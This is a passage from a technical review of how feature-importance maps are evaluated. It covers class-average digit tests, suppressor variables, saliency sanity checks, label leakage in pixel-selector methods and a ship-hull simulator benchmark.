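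Ellinson and colleagues trained on 11,172 images. The models behind all five methods classified at least 99.1 percent of the test images correctly. For each method, they added up the pixel scores in every 3-by-3 window and drew the four highest-scoring windows on sample digits. Only Hide&Seek and an earlier method, REAL-X, consistently marked what they call the "left arcs", which indicate an 8 when present and a 3 when absent. LIME missed the important areas. The areas marked by SHAP and a third selection method, INVASE, varied less from one image to the next, although a good explanation of a single image should adapt to how that digit is written.

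This comparison has two weaknesses. The inventors of one of the five methods judged the pictures, and the methods didn't all explain the same model. SHAP explained a boosted ensemble and LIME a separate neural network, while the other three explained their own predictors. If the boosted ensemble relied on much the same pixels in every image, SHAP's less varied windows described it correctly. More reassuringly, Hide&Seek marked largely the same areas at all six penalty strengths the researchers tried.

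### One map per model from 357 images

D'Agostino and colleagues used the test for rankings over a whole dataset, so each model gets one map. They chose each model's settings by five-fold cross-validation, then measured its accuracy with further cross-validation under 20 random seeds. To draw the maps, they retrained the models on all 357 images. In the table, "DFS" is again the later algorithm of that name, and "selector" is Wojtas and Chen's two-network method.

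| Model | Test accuracy | Errors per 357 images | Verdict on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel network, k-means centres | 99.4% | 2 | Follows the difference |
| Support vector machine | 99.2% | 3 | No map |
| Plain neural network | 99.0% | 4 | No map |
| DFS | 99.0% | 4 | Not explainable |
| Kernel network, learned centres | 98.9% | 4 | No map |
| Random forest | 98.3% | 6 | Follows the difference |
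| XGBoost | 98.3% | 6 | Meaningful, but only a few pixels |
| Selector | 97.5% | 9 | Not explainable |
| Transformer for tables | 97.5% | 9 | No map |

The kernel network's lead was statistically significant, but the test compared repeated splits of the same 357 images, and the gap between first and second place is less than one image. Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a map is meaningful. DFS predicted slightly better than the forest, yet D'Agostino and colleagues found only the forest's map meaningful of the two.

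They made all of these judgments by eye. The maps of the kernel network and the forest emphasised the pixels where the average 3 and the average 8 differ. XGBoost put almost all its importance on a few pixels, as boosting tends to do with redundant features, but the paper still counts its map as meaningful.

The task is easy for the kernel network. Its precision matrix had only one large eigenvalue, so its predictions depended mostly on a single weighted sum of the pixels. Its map shows roughly the absolute sizes of those weights. D'Agostino and colleagues link this to the digits being almost linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum and a threshold can tell nearly all the 3s from the 8s. A good map here is therefore only weak evidence that the network's maps would be good on tasks where pixels matter only in combination.

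### Which digits the experiment used

The paper's description of its digits doesn't match its data. It cites a 1996 study of pen-based handwriting recognition, which collected 250 samples from each of 44 writers. That would be 11,000 digits, of which about 2,200 should be 3s and 8s, but the paper's data has 357. The public version of the pen-based collection also has no pixels to average, because it records each digit as 16 numbers, the coordinates of eight points along the pen's path.

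The experiment almost certainly used the small digits dataset in scikit-learn, the Python library that D'Agostino and colleagues used for several of their models. The dataset fits exactly, with 183 threes and 174 eights (357 in total) among its 1,797 images of 8 by 8 pixels. These images come from a collection of scanned digits separate from the pen-based study, so the citation to that study is probably a mistake.

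The digits were scanned as 32-by-32 grids of black or white cells, then reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. Each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 16, is the number of inked cells in a 4-by-4 block. One pixel can therefore cover much of the width of a pen stroke, and a left-hand stroke of an 8 may take up only two or three pixels. Moving an importance map's brightest pixel by one place can move it off the stroke.

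### The same method, judged twice

Wojtas and Chen had already run the test in 2020 and reached the opposite conclusion about the selector method. They trained on 11,982 MNIST images and tested on 1,984, the same numbers as in the L2X study. All their network methods used fully connected layers, because convolutional layers might have extracted useful features by themselves and made the comparison harder to interpret.

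| Method | Test accuracy | Pixels used | Verdict on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | 99.31% | 85 | Meaningful |
| Averaged input gradient | 99.27% | 784 | Not explainable |
| Random forest | 98.84% | 784 | Similar to the selector's map |
| Deep feature selection | 97.42% | 212 | Not explainable |

The top two methods differ in accuracy by less than one test image. But the selector used only 11 percent of the pixels and matched the accuracy of a network that used all of them, so the chosen pixels must contain nearly all the information needed to tell 3s from 8s. Many other sets of 85 pixels might do almost as well, since neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Training the same network on 85 random pixels would show how much the choice of pixels matters.

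Wojtas and Chen laid the selector's map over the average 3 and the average 8, and found that it highlighted the pixels that distinguish them. The maps from the other four rounds of cross-validation looked much the same, so the result did not depend on a single round. The pictures leave out negative scores, however, which makes the background look cleaner.

The averaged input gradient gave a poor map of an accurate network. One reason may be that many MNIST pixels near the edge of the image are black in every digit. During training, the prediction error doesn't change the first-layer weights on a pixel that is always zero. Without a penalty to shrink them, those weights keep their random starting values, so the network can have a sizeable gradient at a pixel that never varies. A forest can't split on a constant pixel, so it always gives that pixel a score of zero. Its map will therefore have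 a clean border, which makes the map look convincing whether or not it ranks the other pixels well.

The two papers agree about the forest, whose map looked sensible on both sets of digits. The DFS map was poor in both papers, but these results don't confirm each other because Wojtas and Chen tested their own version of the original 2015 method rather than the later algorithm.

For the selector method, D'Agostino and colleagues did use the inventors' code, but almost everything else about the experiment changed.

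| | Wojtas and Chen | D'Agostino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 11,982 | 357 |
| Pixels per image | 784 | 64 |
| Training images per pixel | 15 | 6 |
| Pixels the method had to choose | 85 (11%) | 32 (50%) |
| Hidden layers in the predicting network | Three, with 500, 250 and 100 units | Two, with 32 to 128 units |
| Settings of the search | Tuned for this task | Mostly the code's defaults |
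| Accuracy compared with other methods | Best of four | Joint last of nine |
| Researchers' interest in the result | Inventors of the method | Inventors of a rival method |

So both verdicts can be right. The method may need thousands of images to train its two networks. The number of pixels it had to choose may also matter. If almost any 32 of the 64 pixels are enough to tell a 3 from an 8, the predicting network will do about equally well whichever 32 it gets, and the network that chooses the pixels will have little to learn from. The map also has to mark half the image, even if the digits differ in a much smaller area.

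Further runs could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Shrinking the MNIST images to 8 by 8 pixels while keeping all 11,982 would test the effect of resolution. Training on 357 full-size images would test the effect of sample size. Repeating the small experiment with 7 pixels instead of 32 would bring the selected share close to the original 11 percent. The inventors of competing methods would still judge the pictures by eye unless they agreed on a score beforehand.

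### Scoring the selected patches

Two of the studies of single images did report a number, the accuracy a classifier reaches when it sees only the selected patches. For L2X it was 95.8 percent. Adamczewski, Harder and Park (2020), in *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)*, compared three methods on MNIST 3s and 8s. BIF divides the importance in each image among its 49 patches, with shares that add up to 1, and estimates how uncertain those shares are. The researchers blacked out all but the top patches and gave the images to a classifier trained on complete ones. The table shows its average accuracy in percent over five runs.

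| Patches kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIF | 78.8 | 93.7 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| INVASE | 58.4 | 78.0 | 90.1 | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| L2X | 63.3 | 76.1 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 86.4 |

INVASE chooses a different number of patches for each image, so its columns show results for settings that averaged about the right number. Two patches chosen by BIF were enough for 93.7 percent accuracy, which fits the idea that two short strokes separate the digits. Adamczewski and colleagues thought BIF's patches covered the distinguishing curves of several sample 8s particularly well.

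With four patches, L2X scored 87.1 percent here but 95.8 percent in its inventors' test. Chen and colleagues counted agreement with their model's prediction for the full image rather than with the true label, but that model was 99.7 percent accurate, so this difference explains at most 0.3 points of the gap. Chance may explain more, since the standard deviation between L2X runs was 6.6 points in the BIF comparison. The classifiers and the selectors' training also differed. Scores like these are useful for comparing methods within one experiment but not across papers.

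They also don't measure whether the patches lie on the left-hand strokes. A classifier may be able to tell 3s from 8s using other parts of the digit, and a selector can raise its score by encoding the class in its choice of patches.

### Comparing a map with the class-average difference

A direct score would compare the map with |D_j|. D'Agostino and colleagues calculated an error of this kind for their ship-hull rankings, but they and Wojtas and Chen both judged the digit maps by eye. Three natural scores for the digits are the rank correlation between the map and |D_j|, their top-k overlap, and the share of the map's total importance that falls on the k pixels with the largest |D_j|.

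The best map can depend on which score is used. For example, suppose an image has ten pixels whose class-average differences are 9, 8, 7, 6, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the last three pixels are always blank. The table compares three maps using k = 4.

| Map | Scores of the ten pixels | Spearman correlation | Top-4 overlap | Importance on the top 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 20, 25, 18, 15, 10, 7, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 78% |
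| Noisy background | 20, 25, 18, 15, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 0.60 | 1 | 78% |
| Sparse | 90, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 100% |

The sparse map, which resembles what boosting produces, ranks last on the first two scores and first on the third. Its top-4 overlap is an average because eight pixels tie at zero and two of them must be picked at random to complete the top 4. The noisy map ties with the broad one on both scores that use only the top pixels, but their rank correlations clearly differ.

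Rank correlation treats every pixel alike, so it rewards a map for getting the background right. In an image with many blank pixels, this can dominate the result. Suppose a share b of the pixels never varies, and a map gives those pixels zero but orders all the others at random. Its expected Spearman correlation with |D_j| is about

3b / (3b + (1 − b)²).

If 16 of 64 pixels are blank, b is 0.25 and the correlation is 0.57, even though the map contains no information about where 3s and 8s differ. A forest's score would automatically include this bonus, while the score of a neural network with random weights on its blank pixels would not. Leaving constant pixels out of the calculation removes the bonus, but the order of the many pixels with small differences would still affect the score more than most users would want.

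Top-k overlap ignores that order and measures only how many of the k most different pixels the map finds. It suits the original question better, but the score depends on k and must be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If k equals the number of pixels the selector method had to choose, random selection gives an expected overlap of 50 percent in the small experiment and 11 percent in the MNIST one, so an overlap of 55 percent would be poor in the first but excellent in the second. A researcher should fix k before looking at the maps. A smaller k, such as a tenth of the pixels, lowers the overlap expected by chance, so a good map can exceed it by more.

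The share of importance on the top k pixels favors maps that concentrate importance on a few pixels. A map with a single marked pixel scores 100 percent if that pixel is among the top k and zero if it isn't. The measure is reasonable for checking whether the model assigns importance to the right area, but it doesn't show whether the map covers that area.

Redundant pixels also affect the three scores differently. Liao and colleagues report that their method gave neighbouring pixels notably different importance scores, and regard this as an advantage because it avoids selecting the same information twice. Neighbours on one stroke usually have similar class-average differences, so such a map would have a lower rank correlation and might have a lower top-k overlap. Summing importance scores over small windows first, as Ellinson and colleagues did for their pictures, would reduce both effects.

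Each of these scores needs a baseline. The usual significance test for a rank correlation assumes independent observations, but neighbouring pixels are correlated, so the test would overstate the significance of weak agreement. A better baseline is to shuffle the image labels, retrain the model and score its new map against the original |D_j|. If the real map scores higher than the maps from 99 such runs, its p-value is 0.01. Retraining on the true labels with several seeds would show how much the score varies, which matters for the experiment on 357 images because each of its conclusions is based on a single map.

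## What the difference between average images fails to show

The class-average difference is calculated separately for each pixel, using only its average brightness in each class. A model can also use how much a pixel varies, how it combines with other pixels, or what it reveals about noise elsewhere in the image. When a model does this, a correct importance map will differ from the map of class-average differences. A map can also match those differences without describing the model at all.

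### Classes with identical average images

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses test images built from tetrominoes, the four-block shapes in Tetris. Each image has a T, an L or both on a noisy background, and the paper defines four tasks with two classes each. The last column of the table follows from the paper's formulas for random-noise backgrounds.

| Task | How the classes differ | Class-average difference |
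|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T in the upper left, or an L in the lower right | Shows both shapes |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but each only weakens the noise it covers | Zero everywhere |
| Moving shapes | A T or an L at a random position and rotation | Close to zero everywhere |
| XOR | Both shapes brighten or both darken the image, or one does each | Zero everywhere |

In the XOR task, every pixel of a shape is brighter in half of the images of each class and darker in the other half, so these differences cancel in each class's average. A convolutional network still classified at least 98.5 percent of the test images correctly in each of the last three tasks. A map that marked the two shapes in the XOR task would be right, but the class-average difference used to check it would be leftover noise.

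Comparing each pixel's variance between classes would solve the multiplicative task but not the XOR one, where no pixel is informative alone. The digit test depends heavily on its images being aligned, which the moving shapes are not. The average 3 and the average 8 are recognisable only because every digit fills the same grid. If each digit were shifted by a random amount, the left-hand strokes of some 8s would overlap the middle of others, and the difference between the two averages would blur.

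Joint effects between pixels probably matter little for telling 3s from 8s, since a weighted sum of the pixels separates nearly all of them. But the best weights can still be far from the difference between the two average images.

### A feature that only cancels noise

Let D be the list of class-average differences. If both classes have normally distributed features with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are proportional to

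w = Σ⁻¹·D.

The ideal weights are proportional to D, the difference between the average images, only in special cases, such as when the features are uncorrelated and equally variable within each class. In D'Agostino and colleagues' example with two overlapping classes, both features had the same difference between class averages, but their ideal weights had opposite signs.

A suppressor is the extreme case, with a difference of zero and a large weight. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes a class y, coded −1 or 1, and a disturbance d unrelated to y. The features are x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d. If d is also −1 or 1, there are four equally likely cases.

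| y | d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Knowing only x₂ leaves the two classes equally likely. Knowing only x₁ determines the class when x₁ is 2 or −2 but not when it is 0, so the best possible accuracy with x₁ alone is 75 percent. The rule x₁ − x₂ always gives the right class. The next table lists several scores for the two features, calculated from these four cases.

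| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Class-average difference | 2 | 0 |
| Size of the slope | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP importance, with links between features broken | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance, as the rise in squared error | 4 | 2 |
| Rise in squared error after removing the feature and retraining | 1 | 0.5 |
| Impurity importance in completely random trees | 0.75 bit | 0.25 bit |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

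x₂ scores zero only in the first and last rows. The last row shows what Wilming and colleagues call the pattern approach. It scores a feature by how much it varies together with the model's output, so it would also give zero to both coins in the two-coin puzzle.

Real suppressors can be ordinary variables, such as age. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model needs age to judge whether a reading is high for that patient. Pen thickness could have the same effect in the digits. A grey pixel on the left might be a faint stroke of an 8 or the edge of a thick stroke in a 3. A pixel on the right-hand curve, which both digits share, would show how thick the pen was and so help a model tell the two apart.

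With normally distributed noise, Wilming and colleagues found that the ideal weight on x₂, relative to the weight on x₁, has the size

|c|·s₁/s₂,

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. The ratio has no upper limit. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, it is 1.01, so a ranking by weights would put the suppressor first. Part of this is an effect of units, however. After standardising both features, the ratio becomes |c|·s₁/√(1 + s₁²), which is always below 1 and equals 0.53 in this example. Their formulas for permutation importance also always put x₁ first. In this two-feature problem, then, a suppressor gets some credit under most methods but needn't come out on top.

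### Whether a suppressor is important

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on a model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the target. It argues that a feature should be called important only if it has such a relation. Haufe and colleagues turn this into a requirement called the statistical association property, under which a method may assign importance to a feature only if that feature is statistically associated with the target.

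They base their case on how people use importance scores. A doctor who sees age marked as important for a disease unrelated to age may reject a good model. A researcher may look for a biological link that does not exist. An auditor may find that a model gives weight to a protected attribute, such as sex, and conclude that it discriminates, when the model may only be removing the influence of sex from another measurement.

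However, deleting x₂ in the example lowers the best possible accuracy from 100 to 75 percent. A score of zero for x₂ would badly mislead an engineer deciding which sensors to keep. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that x₂ depends on the class once x₁ is known, which is the stricter data claim. x₂ is relevant under the definition that counts information features carry together.

Taken literally, the association property applies to each feature alone, so it would forbid giving importance to either coin in the two-coin puzzle or to any pixel of the XOR tetrominoes in its supporters' own benchmark. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that the data's construction ties to the target. That works for synthetic data, but not for a table of patients, because nobody knows what process generated it.

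The two sides disagree more about what "using" means than about the facts. If something in the world changes d, x₁ and x₂ change together and the model's output, x₁ − x₂, stays the same. If someone edits only the x₂ column, the output changes. A ranking of what the model computes should therefore include x₂, but a list of signs of the disease should not.

An analyst can test each feature's association with the target separately and then check whether the model uses it. *Feature salience* describes this combination as a way to separate informative features from suppressors. The combination cannot distinguish XOR features from suppressors, because the model uses both and neither is associated with the target on its own. In the digit test, a map that marks the shared right-hand curve disagrees with the difference between the class averages but may still correctly show what the model uses.

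### Noisy backgrounds and whitening

The tetromino images let researchers add suppressors on purpose. Clark and colleagues smoothed the background noise so that neighbouring pixels had similar noise. A model can then use a pixel just outside a shape to estimate the noise under the shape and subtract it. They trained three kinds of model on 64-by-64 images and scored 16 importance methods by the share of importance each assigned to the shapes.

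Most methods did worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. On smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge filter with no access to the model beat nearly all the methods when the shapes moved and in the XOR task. No method was best throughout, and models of similar accuracy sometimes produced very different maps. Since the benchmark counts importance assigned to a suppressor as an error, some maps may have scored low even though they described their models accurately.

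If correlations create suppressors, removing the correlations before training might help. Whitening does this by replacing the features with linear combinations that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested four whitening methods and a related technique, partial regression, on 8-by-8 tetromino images, the same size as the small digits. Three of the whitening methods, which adjust all pixels together, brought the average scores almost back to the level for independent noise, though the gain varied widely between importance methods and models. Cholesky whitening, which processes the pixels in a fixed order, and partial regression helped less.

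Their theory for two features gave the opposite result. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the others can't predict, removed the weight on the suppressor. The four cases above show what happens. The part of x₁ that x₂ can't predict is

x₁ − x₂ = y,

and the part of x₂ that x₁ can't predict is

x₂ − ½·x₁ = ½·(d − y).

The first new feature equals the class, so it is sufficient on its own and the model gives the second a weight of zero. But the first new feature contains x₂, and the second is now correlated with the class although x₂ was not. The whole procedure uses x₂ as much as before, but in the whitening step, which the importance map doesn't cover. With many pixels, each new feature mixes in all the other pixels, and the researchers note that the clean result no longer holds. After any whitening, a bright spot on the map refers to a combination of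 pixels, even if it appears at the position of a single pixel.

### Maps that match the picture but not the model

A model may use only some of the pixels that distinguish the classes. Clark and colleagues regard such a model as just as correct as one that uses them all, so one of their scores measures only the share of importance that falls on the shapes. If a boosting model distinguishes 3s from 8s using only two pixels of the left-hand strokes, a map of those two pixels is complete. A map that coloured in both strokes would look better but would be less accurate, because it would include pixels the model doesn't use.

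A program that ignored the model and returned the class-average difference would get a perfect score on the digit test. No importance method does exactly this, but a method can depend mostly on the image and only slightly on the model.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) showed that a score based on appearance can change greatly while a model's accuracy stays the same. Wang and Wang trained a linear model on MNIST digits and multiplied each weight by the pixel's value to get its exact contribution to a class score. In every image, the pixel with the largest contribution lay inside a box drawn around the digit. They then changed the weights on the top left pixel so that it contributed most to every class score. All ten class scores rose by the same amount, so accuracy stayed at 79.51 percent, but the share of images whose top pixel lay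 inside the box fell from 100 percent to zero.

The second map is accurate about each class score, but the corner pixel never affects which class wins. A map of the difference between two class scores would leave that pixel out, so for 3s and 8s, the map should explain the score for 8 minus the score for 3. Otherwise it can include pixels that raise both scores without changing which class wins.

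### Randomising the weights or the labels

If a map describes what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, though it did no better than guessing on test images.

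Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, both changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Shuffling the labels did change its maps, but they still marked plausible parts of the digits. These maps had looked convincing largely because they traced edges in the image.

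Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After randomisation, their maps still looked like the input and rank correlations of the absolute scores stayed high, but correlations that kept the signs fell to about zero. Adebayo and colleagues note that the effect is strong on MNIST because the background is zero. Multiplying a slope by a brightness of zero gives zero for any model, so the map always has the outline of the digit.

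The formula for blank pixels from the digit test shows how large this effect is. If 80 percent of an image is black and two maps order the remaining pixels independently, the expected rank correlation of their absolute scores is

3 × 0.8 / (3 × 0.8 + 0.2²) = 0.98.

Two networks that have nothing in common could therefore appear to agree almost perfectly. Calculating the correlation only over pixels with ink would remove this effect.

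A forest can have a similar problem, because impurity importance favours features with many values, and pixels in the middle of the grid take more brightness values than those near the edge. A forest trained on shuffled digit labels would probably still produce a map centred on the digit.

A method that fails the weight test once may still reflect the model in other cases. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. The researchers combined two objects in each image and trained one model to recognise a digit and another to recognise a shape. Guided backpropagation passed because its maps marked the object relevant to each model's task and differed from those of a random network. When an image contains only one object, an accurate map and an edge map can look much the same.

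Passing the weight test is also weak evidence that a map shows what the model uses, because a map of pure noise generated from the weights would change completely too. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the researchers ran the test on their own image model and took the large change in the maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses.

### Bright features and sharp edges

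*Feature salience* measured how much importance maps depend on the image and how much on training. The researchers made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first set, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to predict the class. In the second, half of each class had it. The third had no watermarks.

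The first model learned to rely on the watermark. Its AUC was 0.92 on similar test images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The researchers applied five importance methods to all the models and divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 2 when a test image had the watermark and about 1 when it didn't, regardless of the model's training set.

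Across the three training sets, the watermark's presence in the test image explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative or equally common in both classes during training explained only 2 or 3 percent. A user who saw the watermark highlighted in a map could conclude almost nothing about whether the model used it to recognise dogs.

A second experiment changed the lightness of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images than in darker ones, regardless of training. The researchers also inverted the watermarked images, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels, and retrained the models. Accuracy was about the same, but some methods now gave the watermark less importance than its surroundings.

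For example, suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a linear model gives a left-hand pixel a weight of 2 in favour of an 8. The pixel's score, its value times the slope, is 2 where there is a stroke and 0 where there is a gap. If we invert the image, the model needs a weight of −2, plus a constant, to make the same predictions. The stroke now has a value of 0 and a score of 0, while the gap has a value of 1 and a score of −2. The importance has moved from the stroke to the gap, although no prediction has changed.

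A method that multiplies by brightness therefore can't mark the black gap that identifies a 3, however much the model relies on it. The size of the slope is the same under both encodings. SHAP importance is also the same when real digits are the background data, because it measures each pixel against its average rather than against black.

The watermark results come from one type of convolutional network, default settings and maps of single images, so they don't show that forests or whole-dataset rankings have the same fault. Training also had some effect on the results. The methods assigned the watermark more importance in models trained without it than in the others, and including those models raised the share explained by training to between 8 and 31 percent. A new, conspicuous object may really change such a model's output. The evidence against these five methods is strong for the comparison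 that matters most, between an informative watermark and an uninformative one.

### Slopes that mark where the digit could have been

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, designed a digit test with a clearer answer. Each BlockMNIST image has two stacked blocks, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other with a fixed pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Standard networks classified 99.99 percent of test images correctly, and blacking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

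The networks therefore ignored the pattern, but the slopes were large in both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected that the slopes marked places where the digit appears in other images. To check, they put the digit on top in every image, and the slopes on the pattern largely disappeared. They also proved, for a simplified version of the data, that a wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes as well as possible and still have equally steep slopes in every block where the signal might appear. Networks trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to the image didn't have this problem.

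Marking the pattern is an error if the map should explain a single image. If it should explain the whole dataset, both blocks matter, because each contains the digit half of the time. The difference between the class averages would also show a faint 0 minus 1 in both blocks, and the pattern would cancel out. A whole-dataset map of 3s and 8s can therefore be right even if the single-image maps behind it are wrong. Keeping the digits centred reduces the problem for single images as well.

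### Selectors that reveal the label

In L2X and INVASE, the selector (the network that picks the pixels) receives the whole image, so it can classify the image itself and signal the class to the predicting network through its choice of pixels. For example, it could select a pixel on the top stroke for every 3 and one on the bottom stroke for every 8. Both digits have both strokes, so the brightness of the selected pixel doesn't distinguish them. But the predicting network trains together with the selector and learns to predict 3 when the selected pixel is at the top.

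Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that this happens in practice with all ten MNIST digits. They built an independent evaluator, EVAL-X, by training a network on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. Because the hiding had nothing to do with the digit, the evaluator couldn't learn a code. They then gave it the pixels each selector had chosen. A network that saw every pixel reached 97.8 percent accuracy.

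| Selector | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would give about 10 percent accuracy, so L2X's single pixel was almost useless without the code. REAL-X, which the same researchers developed, avoids the problem by training its predictor on randomly hidden pixels, as EVAL-X does. The comparison therefore favors REAL-X, and EVAL-X's training included almost no images with only one visible pixel. But no method could identify ten digits from one pixel without encoding the answer in its choice of pixel, so the conclusion about L2X holds. For each method, Jethani and colleagues also chose the smallest number of pixels that kept accuracy within 5 percent of the full network's. That rule favors settings in which the selector leaks, and L2X might have leaked less with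 more pixels.

The same trick can hide a feature that matters. In three artificial datasets, the sign of one feature determined which of the others affected the target. REAL-X always selected this deciding feature, while L2X selected it only 24 to 62 percent of the time. L2X could leave it out because its choice of the other features already revealed the sign.

Training a new classifier on the selected pixels doesn't reveal the leak, since the new classifier can learn the code too. L2X's earlier result of 95.8 percent on 3s and 8s is less open to this objection because it was measured with the original classifier, which had not been trained on selections and so couldn't have learned the code. However, the blacked-out images were unlike anything in that classifier's training data.

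Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, showed that a selector is free of leaks exactly when the probability of a selection depends only on the values of the selected features, not on the label or the values of unselected features. Their smallest example has two independent features, each 0 or 1, and a target equal to their sum.

| First feature | Second feature | What the selector shows | Target |
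|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First feature is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second feature is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Predicting the sum should require both features, but this selector shows at most one and still reveals the target every time. It breaks the condition because, when the first feature is 1, the selector shows it only if the second, hidden feature is also 1.

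Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that REAL-X reduces the problem without removing its cause, since its selector still has access to every feature. Their method, SUWR, reveals features in steps. Each step can use only the features already revealed and can't hide them again, so they could prove that SUWR never leaks. On 3s and 8s, such a method would have to start from the same pixels in every image. A ranking for the whole dataset is safe for a similar reason. Wojtas and Chen's selector uses the same pixels for every image, so the choice can't reveal any image's class.

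### Controls for a digit test

Classifying each held-back image by whether it lies closer to the average 3 or the average 8 gives a first check on how much of the task the class-average difference covers. If this method is nearly as accurate as the trained models, the averages contain most of what a model needs. If it is much less accurate, the models are using something the averages leave out, and a good importance map may differ from the class-average difference for that reason.

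Several further controls would expose the faults described above.

| Control | Result that counts against the map |
|---|---|
| Score an edge filter, the average digit and a map of each pixel's variance in the same way | The model's map scores no better than these |
| Retrain on shuffled labels, or randomise a network's weights | The map hardly changes |
| Invert the images and retrain | The importance moves although the predictions don't |
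| Swap the left-hand pixels between 3s and 8s | The map marks these pixels, but the model's answers stay the same |
| Give a selector's pixels to an evaluator trained on random hiding | Accuracy falls close to guessing |

Replacing the left side of an 8 with the left side of a 3 is the most direct test of whether a model relies on the left-hand strokes. The resulting image still looks like a digit, so the swap avoids some of the strange inputs that blacking out creates. Swapping an equally large area on the right provides a comparison. The test needs no retraining and works for both forests and networks.

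Planting two marks in the images would test whether a model's map shows a joint effect, which the averages can't show. Each mark would have its own corner and appear in a random half of the images, and the new label would be whether the marks are both present or both absent, or only one is present. The digits and the averages then carry no information about the new label, so if a model predicts it well, its map must show both corners. A forest may fail to learn the rule from 357 images, and then its map can't be judged.

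A researcher can create a suppressor by keeping the original labels and adding the same random brightness to a left-hand pixel and to a normally blank pixel at the edge. The edge pixel is unrelated to the class, but a model can use it to remove the added brightness from the left-hand pixel. Changing only the edge pixel in test images shows whether the model does this. If it does, a map of what the model uses should include the edge pixel, but a map of where 3s and 8s differ should not. The researcher has to choose between these two standards before looking at the maps.

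## Real datasets checked against simulators, experts and retraining

Real datasets contain correlations and noise that artificial ones often leave out. But nobody knows the formula behind a real dataset, so checking a ranking requires a standard from outside the data. A simulator shows how much its output changes when one input changes. Experts can name the features they look at, and earlier research can suggest which features ought to matter. Retraining a model on a few chosen features shows how much information those features contain. These standards measure different things, so a ranking can do well by one and badly by another.

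### A hull simulator with five inert features

D'Agostino and colleagues took their ship-hull data from a naval design problem. Each of the 42 designs has 21 features that change the hull's shape. The target is the hull's resistance coefficient, which a flow simulator calculates. In the version they used to test rankings, five of the features have no effect on the target.

The reference scores come from the simulator. At each of 84 points, the researchers changed one feature at a time by a small step and divided the change in output by the size of the step to get a slope. A feature's reference score is its average absolute slope. Each point takes 22 simulations, one at the point itself and one per feature, for a total of 1,848, or 44 times as many as the models were trained on. The scores are still estimates, so the order of features with similar scores is uncertain. If a feature's absolute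 slope has a standard deviation as large as its average, the standard error is about 11 percent of the score (1/√84).

| Model | Training error | Test error | Dismissed the five inert features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel network, learned centres | 0.020 | 0.071 | Yes |
| Selector | 0.073 | 0.077 | No |
| DFS | 0.048 | 0.300 | No |
| XGBoost | 0.001 | 0.794 | Yes |
| Random forest | 0.342 | 0.902 | No |

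The errors appear to be in standard deviations of the target, so a model that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1. The forest did little better than that, so we can't learn much about hulls from its ranking. XGBoost reproduced its training designs almost exactly but also predicted new ones poorly. It still identified all five inert features as unimportant. The selector method did not identify all five, although its test error was a tenth of XGBoost's.

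Part of XGBoost's success may be luck. Boosting often concentrates importance on a few features, as it did with the digits. A method that credited only three of the 21 features, chosen at random, would avoid all five inert ones 42 percent of the time. Counting how many of the 16 active features each method also dismissed would guard against mistaking such luck for accuracy.

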